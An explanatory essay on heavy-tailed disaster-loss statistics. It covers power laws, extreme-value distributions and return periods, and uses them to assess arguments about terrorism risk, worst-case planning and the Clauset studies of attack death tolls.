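# Heavy-tailed disaster losses, small samples and the case for worst-case planning

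## Power laws, tails and return periods

A loss distribution describes how probable disasters of different sizes are. In a heavy-tailed loss distribution, the largest events are rare but too probable to ignore, and a few of them can account for much of the total loss. Researchers have fitted such distributions to deaths in terrorist attacks, hurricane damage, wars and some floods. The fitted curve gives some probability to an event ten times worse than the worst on record, and a smaller probability to one a hundred times worse. This has suggested an argument for worst-case planning, which means choosing protection by the worst outcome considered possible, with little or no regard to its probability. If the possible loss has no limit, the argument goes, perhaps spending on prevention should have none either. Economics and decision theory both bear on whether the argument works, but it starts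 from statistics, and much of the disagreement depends on how fast the probability of a loss falls as its size increases.

### Thin tails and heavy tails

Human height is the standard example of a thin-tailed quantity. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* reports that most adults are about 180 cm tall, and that the tallest and shortest men on record were 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. The populations of American towns vary far more. In the 2000 census, New York had 8 million people and Duffield, Virginia, had 52, a ratio of more than 150,000. The average therefore predicts a man's height well but a town's population poorly.

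Deaths from falling furniture also have a thin tail. Suchy (2024), in *Product Instability or Tip-Over Injuries and Fatalities*, counted 217 reported deaths in the United States from toppling furniture, televisions and appliances between January 2013 and July 2023. That is about 20 a year, though the data for the last years are incomplete. One accident can usually kill only the one or two people underneath, so a toll of thousands in one year would take thousands of separate accidents.

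Terrorism has no such built-in limit. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, examined 9,101 attacks since 1968 that killed at least one person. The average attack killed 4.35 people, while the largest, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749, more than 600 times the average. By comparison, the tallest man on record was about one and a half times as tall as the average man. The researchers also describe what would happen if Americans' heights followed a power law with roughly the true average. Nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, while 180 million would stand 17 cm high, keeping the average down.

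Heavy tails make averages unreliable. The blog Slate Star Codex illustrated this with newspaper comparisons of American deaths from terrorism and from falling furniture since September 2001, in which furniture had killed more people. The blog roughly estimated that terrorism killed 5 to 10 people a year if the count starts on 12 September 2001, but about 200 a year if it starts two days earlier. Moving the start date by two days would hardly change the furniture figure.

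### Exceedance probability and the power law

The exceedance probability of a size x, written P(X > x), is the chance that an event's size X is greater than x. It falls as x grows. In an exponential distribution, every fixed addition to size (25 more deaths, say) cuts the exceedance probability by the same factor. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its exceedance probability falls more slowly than an exponential as size grows. This definition includes power-law tails, but Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of environmental economics, call those "fat" and keep "heavy" for tails that fall faster than a power law but slower than an exponential.

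A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution with this exceedance probability:

P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−a), for x at or above u

The tail exponent is a, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. The formula applies only to sizes above the threshold u. A threshold is necessary because x^(−a) grows without limit as x approaches zero and because, as Newman notes, few real quantities follow a power law among their small values. A power law reported for a type of disaster therefore usually describes only the larger events in the record.

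Suppose that attacks that kill more than 10 people follow a power law with u = 10 and a = 1.4, round numbers close to the fit in Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard's *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012). Doubling the number of deaths then divides the exceedance probability by 2^1.4, or about 2.6, whether the increase is from 20 to 40 or from 2,000 to 4,000. Newman shows that only a power law keeps the same shape at every scale, which is why it is also called a "scale-free distribution".

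An exponential distribution with the same threshold and the same average size (35 deaths, as worked out below) makes a useful comparison:

| Deaths | Chance that an attack above the threshold is bigger: power law, a = 1.4 | The same chance: exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 67% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 630 | below 1 in 10^17 |
| 2,749 | about 1 in 2,600 | below 1 in 10^47 |
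| 10,000 | about 1 in 16,000 | below 1 in 10^173 |

The exponential and power-law curves are still within a factor of two of each other at 100 deaths. An event with 1,000 deaths is practically impossible under the exponential, but under the power law we would expect a long enough record to contain one.

Conte and Kelly point out that with a power-law tail, the largest event so far is a poor guide to the size of the next one that exceeds it. In the example, attacks that exceed any given size x average x multiplied by a/(a − 1), or 3.5x. An attack known to have killed more than 100 people has an expected toll of 350, and one known to have killed more than 1,000 has an expected toll of 3,500. Under the exponential, the expected toll is always 25 more than the number of deaths the attack is known to have exceeded.

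### Three ways to quote the same tail

Different literatures report the weight of a tail by different numbers. Physicists and the authors of the terrorism papers usually work with the probability density, the curve whose area over a range of sizes gives the probability of that range. For a power law the density is

p(x) = (a/u)(x/u)^(−(a + 1))

so it falls with an exponent one larger than a. That larger number is the density exponent, alpha = a + 1. Extreme-value statistics, the branch that deals with maxima and other rare large values, uses a shape parameter, xi, which for a power-law tail equals 1/a. It runs the other way: a bigger xi means a heavier tail.

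| Tail exponent a | Density exponent alpha | Shape xi | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.25 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.71 | finite | infinite |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | finite | infinite |
| 3.8 | 4.8 | 0.26 | finite | finite |

The columns are easy to mix up, and the consequences are large, since an exponent of 1.8 means an infinite average if it is alpha and a finite one if it is a. Readers can't rely on the symbols alone, because some authors write alpha for what is here a, and *Neighbourhood flood damage amplifies mortgage default cascades* (2026) draws on a flood study that gives xi the opposite sign.

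### When the mean and the variance are infinite

The expected loss, or mean, is the average of all possible losses, each weighted by its probability. For a power law, one way to work it out is to cut the range of sizes into bands, each twice as wide as the last: 10 to 20 deaths, 20 to 40, 40 to 80 and so on. Moving up one band doubles the sizes and divides the probability by 2^a, so the band's contribution to the mean changes by a factor of 2^(1 − a). With a = 1.4 that factor is 0.76. The first band contributes about 8.5 deaths, the second 6.4, the third 4.9, and the endless series adds up to a finite total. The formula for the total is

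mean = u × a/(a − 1), provided that a is greater than 1

which gives 10 × 1.4/0.4 = 35 deaths. If a equals 1, each band contributes as much as the one before, and the sum of infinitely many equal contributions is infinite. Below 1 the contributions grow. A power law therefore has an infinite mean whenever a is 1 or less.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it is finite only if the average squared size is finite. Squares quadruple when sizes double, so each band adds 2^(2 − a) times as much to the average squared size as the band before it. With a = 1.4 that factor is about 1.5, so the contributions keep growing and the variance is infinite, as it is for every power law with a at or below 2.

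A distribution can have an infinite mean even though every finite sample from it has a finite average. Newman puts the intensity of wars in this class, with alpha at about 1.8. He explains that repeated samples yield wildly different averages, occasionally an enormous one, so the average of one sample is a poor guide to the next. Infinite variance with a finite mean is a milder problem. The sample average slowly approaches the mean, but the sample standard deviation (the square root of the variance) never settles and jumps whenever an event sets a new record. The 9,101 attacks have a standard deviation of 31.58 deaths, seven times their mean, and very few events account for most of it.

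The mean in this example is finite, but it depends heavily on rare, large attacks. Half of all attacks above the threshold kill fewer than about 16 people, though the mean is 35. The 9% of attacks that kill more than 57 people account for half of the expected deaths. Fewer than one in 2,000 attacks above the threshold would kill more than the 2,749 people who died in New York, but attacks that large account for about 11% of the expected deaths. An estimate of the mean from a record without such an attack would probably be too low.

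### Distributions that resemble a power law

The lognormal and the stretched exponential are heavy-tailed alternatives to the power law for the same data. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a normal distribution. In a stretched exponential, the exceedance probability is proportional to exp(−lambda × x^beta), where beta lies between 0 and 1; beta = 1 would give an ordinary exponential. Both tails fall more slowly than an exponential but eventually faster than any power law. Their means and variances are always finite, so a heavy-tailed quantity does not necessarily have an infinite mean or variance.

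The usual visual test is to plot exceedance probability against size with logarithmic scales on both axes, where a power law appears as a straight line with slope −a. A lognormal curves, but the curve may be too gradual to see in a limited record. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 artificial values above 15 from each of a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three plots looked roughly straight. For their lognormal, the exponent that an analyst would read off the density rises from about 1.6 at size 15 to 2.2 at size 150 and 2.8 at size 1,500, a change that would be barely noticeable in data spanning a single factor of ten. A formal test also did not reject the power law for any of the three distributions when the sample had 100 values or fewer.

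Power laws are also hard to tell from lognormals in real records. Clauset and colleagues examined 24 data sets for which researchers had proposed power laws and could exclude the lognormal in only one, the sizes of files sent over the web. A power law, a lognormal and a stretched exponential all remained plausible for some data sets, including deaths in terrorist attacks and counts of North American birds by species. Newman's earlier review had listed the bird counts as an example that does not follow a power law.

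The choice of curve matters mainly because, according to the same paper, curves that fit the observed range equally well can give enormously different forecasts of rare, very large events.

Another possibility is a tapered or truncated power law, which follows a power law over part of its range and then falls off faster or stops at some large size. An exponential taper or a hard stop makes the mean and variance finite whatever the exponent. Clauset and colleagues found that a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted clearly better than a pure power law for almost a dozen of their data sets, including forest fires and earthquakes.

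### The two extreme-value distributions

Hydrologists usually model floods with two families of distributions that are more flexible than a pure power law. Limit theorems justify both families as approximations for very large values, and with either one hydrologists can estimate from the data whether the tail is heavy.

The generalized extreme value distribution, or GEV, describes the largest value in each year. If M is the year's highest river flow, then

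P(M ≤ x) = exp{−[1 + xi (x − mu)/sigma]^(−1/xi)}

wherever the square bracket is positive. The location mu says roughly where typical yearly maxima lie, the scale sigma says how widely they vary, and the shape xi governs the tail. When xi is zero the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(x − mu)/sigma]}.

The generalized Pareto distribution, or GPD, describes every value above a threshold u, however many fall in one year:

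P(X > x, given X > u) = [1 + xi (x − u)/sigma]^(−1/xi)

and, when xi is zero, exp[−(x − u)/sigma], which is the plain exponential. Its sigma is generally a different number from the GEV's. If sigma happens to equal xi × u, the expression reduces to (x/u)^(−1/xi), exactly the power law above with a = 1/xi. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, accordingly treat the GPD as a slightly disturbed power law and set xi to 1/1.4 to match an alpha of 2.4.

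The sign of xi means the same thing in both families:

- If xi is positive, the tail is heavy and far out it behaves like a power law with exponent 1/xi. For yearly maxima this is the Fréchet type.
- If xi is zero, the tail is exponential. This is the Gumbel type.
- If xi is negative, sizes have an upper limit, which for the GPD lies at u + sigma/|xi|. This is the Weibull type.

*Coastal flood implications of 1.5°C, 2.0°C, and 2.5°C temperature stabilization targets* (2017) fits the GPD to tide-gauge records and links positive values of the shape parameter, xi, to coasts with frequent extreme floods, such as those from cyclones. The shape is the hardest parameter to estimate, which *Bayesian regional flood frequency analysis for large catchments* (2018) attributes to the complicated way xi enters the formula.

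Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022), in *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, added historical floods to the gauge record for the river Ahr in western Germany and obtained a median xi of 0.26. This tail is heavy, but much less so than in the terrorism example. Its exponent is about 3.8, so the mean and the variance are both finite. Far out in the tail, doubling the flow divides the exceedance probability by about 14, whereas doubling the deaths in the terrorism example divides it by 2.6.

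An xi of 0.26 is fairly high for rivers. *Neighbourhood flood damage amplifies mortgage default cascades* cites a prior for yearly maximum floods with a mean of 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.122 and limits of −0.5 and 0.5. *Approximate Bayesian inference for analysis of spatio-temporal flood frequency data* (2019) confines xi to the same interval for 554 British river stations. Since xi below 0.5 means a above 2, models with these limits always give a finite variance, even if the true variance is infinite. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) describes European flood thresholds based on a Gumbel fit, which is more restrictive because it sets xi to zero.

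A river's flow and the damage it does can have different tail exponents. If damage rose with the cube of the flow, as a hypothetical example, an exponent of 3.8 for flow would become about 1.3 for damage, so damage would have infinite variance even though flow had finite variance. Hurricanes show a similar contrast. Conte and Kelly judge hurricane intensity to be thin-tailed, because Hurricane Patricia's central pressure in 2015 beat the previous record by only 1.1%, but their earlier work found an infinite variance for hurricane damage.

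### Return periods

Engineers and officials seldom speak of exceedance probabilities. They prefer the return period, which is one divided by the yearly exceedance probability. A 100-year flood is a flood of such a size that the chance of reaching or exceeding it in any one year is 1%. In the GEV, the size with a return period of T years, known as the return level, is

x_T = mu + (sigma/xi) × {[−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−xi) − 1}

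for any xi other than zero.

*Extreme Value Analysis based on Blockwise Top-Two Order Statistics* (2025) fits a Fréchet distribution to rainfall on the wettest day of each year at Köln-Stammheim, near Cologne. The tail exponent is about 3.3, so here too the mean and variance are finite. The estimated 100-year level is about 112 mm. In 2021 the station recorded 154 mm in a day, about 38% above that level, and the fitted curve gives this amount a return period of 280 years.

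The GPD and power laws for single events give a probability per event, which must be multiplied by the number of events a year to get a yearly probability. The result is approximate and holds only as long as it is small. In the terrorism example, about one in 630 attacks above the threshold kills more than 1,000 people. If five attacks a year passed the threshold, an attack of that size would have a yearly probability of about 0.8% and a return period of roughly 126 years.

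The phrase "100-year flood" misleads people into expecting one such flood per century, at regular intervals. The US Geological Survey (USGS), the agency that gauges American rivers, tries to correct this in USGS's *Floods*: the calculation treats years as independent, so each begins with the same 1% chance, even the year after a great flood. The chance of at least one T-year flood in n years is then

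1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring each year. Ventura County Public Works' *Frequently Asked Questions on Flood Statistics* (2007) puts the chance of at least one during a 50-year project at 39.5%. Over 100 years, the chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The expected number of such floods in a century is exactly one, but there is about a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. These figures are correct only if the annual chance is really 1% and stays the same from year to year.

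## The argument from a heavy tail to unlimited prevention

Written out in full, the argument for unlimited prevention has five premises:

1. Above some threshold, losses follow a power law.
2. The power law continues beyond every event on record.
3. The expected loss is therefore enormous, or even infinite.
4. It is worth paying for prevention up to the amount of expected loss that it avoids.
5. Prevention removes a real share of the expected loss.

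If all five hold, the argument concludes, no budget for prevention is too large.

A heavy tail justifies unlimited prevention only if it makes the expected loss infinite. Suppose, as before, that five attacks a year kill more than 10 people each, with a tail exponent of 1.4 and an average toll of 35. The variance is infinite, but the expected toll is finite, at 175 deaths a year. A measure that stops one attack in ten, whatever its size, saves 17.5 lives a year on average. Mueller and Stewart, in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, a critique of American counterterrorism spending, cite a value of $7.5 million per life from an assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security. At that value, the measure justifies spending up to about $131 million a year.

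Premise 1 is a claim about records, and the evidence on terrorism deaths and floods bears on it directly. Even if we reject the premise, a risk may still be large. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) found that a lognormal distribution fits the historical record of epidemic deaths well enough that a power-law tail is unproven, but also that lognormal risks can be enormous.

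Premise 2 claims more than any record can establish. A short record can miss a heavy tail or suggest one that isn't there, so assessing the premise requires understanding how small samples behave and using the methods of extreme-value statistics. It also requires considering physical limits, since no attack can kill more people than are alive. Premise 3 depends on the tail exponent, because the expected loss is infinite only if the exponent is 1 or less and the power law holds for losses of any size.

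Premises 4 and 5 concern how much protection to buy. Premise 4 is the ordinary rule of cost-benefit analysis, but the rule cannot rank measures when the expected loss is infinite, because any measure that removes a fixed share of that loss is worth any price. Premise 5 fails for protection that works only against disasters up to a certain size. A flood wall stops floods lower than its top, but if the expected loss is infinite, it is infinite because of the higher floods, so it remains infinite after the wall is built.

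### Terrorists, furniture and bathtubs

A popular argument on the opposite side is that terrorism gets too much attention and money, because household accidents kill more people each year. In *You Might Have Missed*, a column for the Council on Foreign Relations, Micah Zenko dates his version, about falling furniture and televisions, to 2012. Andrew Shaver, then a doctoral student at Princeton, made the comparison ten days after the Paris attacks, in Good Authority's *You're more likely to be fatally crushed by furniture* (2015). He wrote that since the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans had been no more likely to be killed by terrorists than by unstable televisions and furniture. A blog post from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used police officers instead and estimated that they were eight times as likely as terrorists to kill an American. It argued that such counts can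 guide public policy on reducing deaths.

Shaver's comparison depends on the word "since". Scott Alexander answered it in *Terrorists vs. Chairs*, the Slate Star Codex post that compared counts starting two days apart. Mueller and Stewart's totals for the United States show the same effect:

| Period | Terrorism deaths | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2016 | 117 | 8 |
| 1970–2016, without 2001 | 481 | 10 |
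| 1970–2016 | 3,463 | 74 |
| 2001–2016 | 3,099 | 194 |

Falling furniture, televisions and appliances kill about 20 Americans a year by Suchy's count. Vancouver Is Awesome's *When cows, bedding and furniture attack* gives 349 deaths for 2000 to 2011, or about 29 a year. Terrorism therefore ranks above furniture in the two periods that include 2001 and below it in the two that don't. Some versions of the comparison use different periods for the two hazards. WHYY's *Terrorism in perspective* compares 45 deaths in jihadist attacks after 11 September with 92 deaths from falling furniture in the first decade of the century, which includes 11 September.

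The bathtub comparison depends less on the choice of period. Mueller and Stewart count 431 bathtub drownings in 2011, more than any of the averages in the table. On their figures, a period that includes 2001 has to be shorter than about seven years for terrorism to have the higher average. The starting date still changes the size of the gap. Bathtubs look about six times as deadly as terrorism over 1970–2016, but more than fifty times as deadly over 2002–2016.

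Averaging over a fixed number of years doesn't solve the problem. A 15-year average at the end of 2015 would have included 2001 and come to about 200 deaths a year. A year later it would have been 8, even though a gunman had killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to Haiti, where an earthquake killed about 100,000 people on 12 January 2010. Earthquakes kill fewer Haitians than furniture does if the count starts the day after, but about 20,000 a year if it starts the day before. Alexander considers neither date fair, since one minimises the toll and the other maximises it, and suggests using a long, arbitrary period such as the last fifty years. Even that may not help for terrorism, because the attacks of 2001 probably changed the risk by making terrorists more ambitious, security forces more watchful, or both.

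Some hazards are too rare to appear in the records of any period. No giant asteroid has ever killed a human being, so every count of deaths is zero. Alexander assumes that one hits every ten million years and would kill a billion people, an average of 100 deaths a year. A friend of Alexander's who supports the war on terror has a similar worry, that a group will steal a nuclear weapon and kill three million people. One such attack per century would average 30,000 deaths a year.

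The multiplication is correct, but the nuclear figure depends entirely on the assumed frequency. Mueller and Stewart recall that in 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. If he had been right, the chance of eleven years without one would have been only about 9%. At the friend's rate of one attack per century, it is about 90%, so eleven years without an attack count heavily against Garwin's estimate but hardly at all against the friend's.

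### The critics and the Cato reply

In Bloomberg View's *Stop Telling Me How Dangerous My Bathtub Is*, Justin Fox objects to comparing the risks of terrorism and bathtubs, because terrorism spreads fear and threatens civil order, and because bathtubs are useful. His statistical objection is that household accidents add up to about the same total every year, whereas even 50 years of terrorism data may not be enough to predict the next year with confidence. Before American house prices began to fall in 2006, they had not fallen nationally for more than 50 years. Baruch Fischhoff, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, told Fox that people who look only at the average "are doing the analysis wrong".

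Kenneth Anderson (2017), in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, a post on the national security site Lawfare, adds that the comparison ends the analysis too early. Once someone accepts a 1-in-4-million chance of death as the central fact, no security measure seems worth assessing, so nobody asks what each one costs and prevents.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, rejects all comparisons between heavy-tailed and thin-tailed risks. He considers it a basic error to have pointed out that only two Americans died of Ebola in 2016. If two billion people died suddenly, he argues, Ebola would be a far more likely cause than diabetes or entanglement in bedsheets. One person's infection raises the neighbours' risk, unlike a drowning in a swimming pool.

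This explains why an epidemic can grow and drownings can't, but it leaves out how likely a huge death toll is, which a government needs to know to set a budget. Given two billion deaths, the chance that Ebola caused them may be close to 100%, even while the chance of two billion deaths is tiny. A ban on comparison also doesn't help a government divide money between the two hazards. Expected losses can be compared whenever both are finite, even if the tails are very different, although the heavy-tailed one is much harder to estimate.

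Mueller, a political scientist and Cato senior fellow, and Stewart, an engineer, reply that uneven losses don't rule out sensible analysis. They point to tornadoes, whose yearly death toll can vary twentyfold. The comparison is weak, since terrorism killed nearly 300 times as many Americans in 2001 as in the average other year between 1970 and 2016. But their main argument is a cost-benefit test that includes large attacks and generous estimates of the harm from fear. They put domestic counterterrorism spending at about $115 billion a year, and the total cost of an attack like the London bombings of 2005 at $5 billion. The spending would have to prevent 23 such attacks every year to pay for itself. For attacks on the scale of 11 September, which they cost at $250 billion, it would have to prevent roughly one every two years.

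The test covers attacks only up to the size of the worst on record. If a stolen nuclear weapon killed three million people, the loss would be $22.5 trillion at $7.5 million per death, not counting property damage. For that threat alone to justify spending $115 billion a year on counterterrorism, the spending would have to lower the yearly probability of such an attack by about half a percentage point. If such attacks would otherwise happen once a century on average, counterterrorism would have to prevent about half of them.

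Whether it prevents anything like that many depends on premise 5, which is disputed. Taleb holds that terrorism is rare because of the attention it gets, and that it may get out of control if vigilance relaxes. Mueller and Stewart examined 124 Islamist plots against the United States between 2001 and 2017, of which the authorities broke up 97. Most of the plotters were amateurs, and Mueller and Stewart estimate that without the arrests the yearly death toll might have risen from 6 to 12 or perhaps 18. That estimate is reasonable for ordinary plots, but it is little help in judging the risk from rare, exceptionally destructive ones, which matter most under a heavy tail and are the least likely to appear among 124 cases.

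A commentary in Gant News defends high spending on different grounds, arguing that terrorism deserves far more money than bathtub accidents because human nature makes people fear it more. If right, this argument would hold even if every attack were small, so it does not depend on a heavy tail.

### Three meanings of planning for the worst

People who reject the furniture comparison often say that governments should plan for the worst. This phrase can mean three policies, which use probability in very different ways.

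One policy is to include the tail when calculating expected losses. In the example with a tail exponent of 1.4, only 4% of attacks above the threshold kill more than 100 people, but they account for 40% of the expected deaths. Including them raises the value of the measure that stops one attack in ten from about $79 million a year to $131 million, which increases the justified budget by two-thirds.

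Another is to design for a largest credible event. Engineers might choose the biggest flood they consider credible and build a dam to survive it. They use probability to decide which floods are credible but not to design the dam, which is the same whether the chosen flood has a return period of 1,000 years or 100,000. A power law is scale-free, so it provides no natural cutoff for what counts as credible. Planners can also choose the wrong event. Schneier on Security's *Taleb on the Limitations of Risk Management* (2008) quotes an interview in which Taleb calls this a Maginot Line problem, after the fortifications France built against a repeat of the First World War. Taleb warns that planners overestimate the probability of the scenarios they examine, at the expense of those they don't.

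The remaining policy ignores probability once a catastrophe seems possible. Its best-known form is the "one percent doctrine", which the journalist Ron Suskind attributes to Dick Cheney, the former American vice president. In PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind describes a November 2001 briefing about a meeting between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists. Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaida to build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...".

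An expected-loss calculation gives a 1% chance one hundredth of the weight of a certainty, while Cheney's rule treats it as a certainty, and the difference can reverse a decision. A 1% chance of an attack that kills three million people amounts to 30,000 expected deaths, so a war that removed the threat but killed 100,000 people would cause more deaths than it was expected to prevent. Cheney's rule would still favor the war because it counts all three million deaths.

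Sunstein (2007), in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, warns against both panic and utter neglect. Jeremy Waldron's review in the London Review of Books reports Sunstein's objection that the 1% doctrine gives too little weight to the downsides of the response, which can include new catastrophes. Waldron uses Iraq as an example. Officials who sincerely suspected that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction would have put the chance well above 1%, so the doctrine called for action, and the invasion led to tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths. The doctrine also provides no way to prioritize when many threats exceed 1% at once.

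Refuting the furniture comparison supports only an expected-loss calculation. The critics show that a count over a short period omits rare attacks that account for much of the expected loss. The remedy is to include those attacks, each weighted by its probability. Alexander's asteroid would kill a billion people, but it counts as 100 deaths a year because it comes once in ten million years. Cheney's rule would either ignore the asteroid, because its yearly chance is far below 1%, or, with a lower cut-off, treat a billion deaths as certain. The refutation also doesn't identify a largest credible event, since it gives no reason to stop at one size and ignore the next.

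The corrected sum may still be modest. Alexander thinks people probably do overestimate terrorism, and Fox believes some Americans fear it more than is reasonable. Anderson accepts that countermeasures can cost more than they are worth even when they work. Taleb goes further than these critics and would rather insulate against harm than try to estimate probabilities, because he says estimates of heavy tails carry huge errors. That claim needs its own evidence, regardless of how many people furniture kills each year.

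## What the record of terrorism deaths shows

The best-known evidence for the first premise, that losses follow a power law, in the case of terrorism comes from Clauset, Young and Gleditsch. They studied 9,101 deadly attacks from a worldwide database run by the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism in the United States. The 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people closely followed a power law with alpha = 2.38, or a = 1.38.

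Earlier models of terrorism had produced nothing like this. The researchers took a published regression that uses a country's type of government, income, past attacks and similar factors to predict how many attacks it suffers, and refitted it to predict deaths. Its largest prediction for any single attack was below 10 deaths.

The power law also held within subsets of the data, but the exponent varied. For total casualties, both dead and injured, alpha was 2.02 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and 2.51 elsewhere. It was 1.9 for attacks with fire, 2.37 for firearms and 2.52 for explosives. These differences matter for extrapolation, because a mixture of power laws with different exponents is not itself a power law. The group with the lowest alpha has the heaviest tail, so it accounts for nearly all attacks above a large enough size, even if it is a small part of the record.

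The exponent for deaths also rose from about 2 to about 2.5 after 1997. This may reflect a change in the database, which began to include many more purely domestic attacks in 1998, rather than a change in terrorism itself.

### Fitting and testing the curve

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out a four-step procedure for deciding whether data follow a power law and applied it to the same 9,101 attacks.

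The exponent comes from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed sizes most probable. If n attacks reach the threshold u, and their sizes are x₁ to xₙ, then

a = n / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₙ/u)]

The estimate of a is one divided by the average logarithm of an attack's size relative to the threshold. Its standard error is about a/√n, or 0.06 for 547 attacks. Because deaths come in whole numbers, the researchers numerically solve a slightly different equation based on the same idea.

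Many older studies estimated alpha by fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tested this method and maximum likelihood on 10,000 artificial whole numbers with a true alpha of 2.5. Maximum likelihood gave 2.49, while the straight line gave 1.5, with an error estimate too small to reveal the mistake. A researcher relying on the straight line would wrongly conclude that the distribution had an infinite mean.

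To choose the threshold, the researchers fit the exponent at each candidate value and measure the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the observed exceedance curve and the fitted one. They keep the threshold with the smallest gap. Too low a threshold includes small attacks that don't follow the power law, and too high a threshold discards usable data. For terrorism, the method gave a threshold of 12 deaths, give or take 4. Allowing for uncertainty about the threshold raised the error in alpha from 0.06 to about 0.2.

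A power law can be fitted to any data, so the third step checks whether the fit is plausible. The researchers generate thousands of artificial records that follow the fitted power law above the threshold, refit each one from scratch, and measure its Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from its own fit. The p-value is the share of artificial records that fit worse than the real one. They reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. For terrorism p was 0.68, so chance alone could explain how far the real record deviates from a power law.

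The last step compares the power law with other curves. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the observed sizes are under one curve than under another, and a second p-value is used to judge whether the difference could be due to chance. In the table, a positive score favors the power law.

| Rival curve | Score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.46 | 0.01 |
| Stretched exponential | 0.77 | 0.44 |
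| Lognormal | −0.28 | 0.78 |
| Power law with an exponential cut-off | −0.08 | 0.70 |

Only the exponential fits clearly worse than the power law. The lognormal fits very slightly better, but the difference is too small to be meaningful at this sample size. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch had rejected the lognormal for these same attacks, which had looked like good evidence for a power law, but the direct comparison removed that evidence. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman rated the support for a power law in terrorism as "moderate", meaning that it fits well but other distributions are also plausible. The record is therefore much stronger evidence for a heavy tail than for a power law specifically.

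### The chance of an attack the size of 11 September

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, by Clauset and Woodard, assesses how surprising the New York attack was, given all the others. It uses a later version of the database, with 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. The power law again passed the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.40), with alpha = 2.4 for the 994 attacks that killed at least 10 people. Clauset and Woodard quoted the earlier results for 9,101 attacks to compare the power law with other curves. They could not rule out the lognormal or the stretched exponential, so they made estimates with both of these as well as the power law.

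They first removed the New York attack so that it would not affect the fitted curve. The largest remaining attack was a coordinated truck bombing at Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, which killed about 500 people. They then drew 13,273 attacks at random from the remaining record, allowing repeats. They fitted a curve to the tail of this new record and calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths. They did this 10,000 times and averaged the results. The spread of the results gave a 90% interval, though Cui and colleagues showed by simulation that such intervals can be too narrow.

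| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 | 29.9% | 20.3–40.5% |
| Power law, threshold chosen anew each time | 34.7% | 18.2–66.9% |
| Stretched exponential, threshold 10 | 18.7% | 11.5–27.2% |
| Lognormal, threshold 10 | 11.2% | 6.3–17.2% |

The power-law figure can be checked by hand. The New York toll was 274.9 times the threshold, so the chance that an attack above the threshold is at least that large is 274.9^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. Among 994 attacks, the expected number that large is 0.38. If such attacks occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%.

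Starting the power law at one death instead of ten would give only 18%. That curve puts 4.0% of deadly attacks at 10 deaths or more, but the actual share was 7.5%, so it underestimates how common large attacks are.

Clauset and Woodard conclude that an attack as large as the one in New York was not a statistical fluke. They would have called it an outlier if its probability had been below 1%, but all the estimates are far above that. The conclusion holds whichever of the three curves is right, although the estimated probability varies by a factor of about three across them. The estimates must differ more for still larger attacks, because the power law eventually falls most slowly.

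The same arithmetic shows a slight weakness in the power law. With 994 attacks and a = 1.4, we would expect about four with more than 500 deaths. The record has one, New York, or two if Sinjar's toll exceeded 500. A shortfall that large would occur by chance 8% of the time without Sinjar and 22% with it. That is too often to reject the power law, but we would also see a shortfall if the tail bent downwards.

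The power law fitted less well in the Global Terrorism Database, run by the University of Maryland, which uses a broader definition of terrorism and lists 38,255 deadly attacks for 1970–2007. The best fit had alpha = 2.91 above 39 deaths, but it failed the goodness-of-fit test. Clauset and Woodard suggest that rounding may be the reason, because tolls such as 20, 100 and 200 are unusually common in this database. They estimated the probability of an attack the size of the one in New York at 53%, with an interval from 11.5% to 84.8%. This estimate could be higher than the earlier one, even though the best single fit had a lighter tail, because alpha was close to 2.4 in many of the resampled records.

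For attacks in OECD countries, the estimated chance was 2.8% with a threshold selected by the method and 22.5% with a threshold fixed at 10 deaths, an eightfold difference.

### Disputes about the tail

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published six responses to the paper. Introducing the exchange in *Editorial*, Paddock (2013) notes that the discussants questioned the quality of terrorism data and the assumption that attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Several also questioned the shape of the tail.

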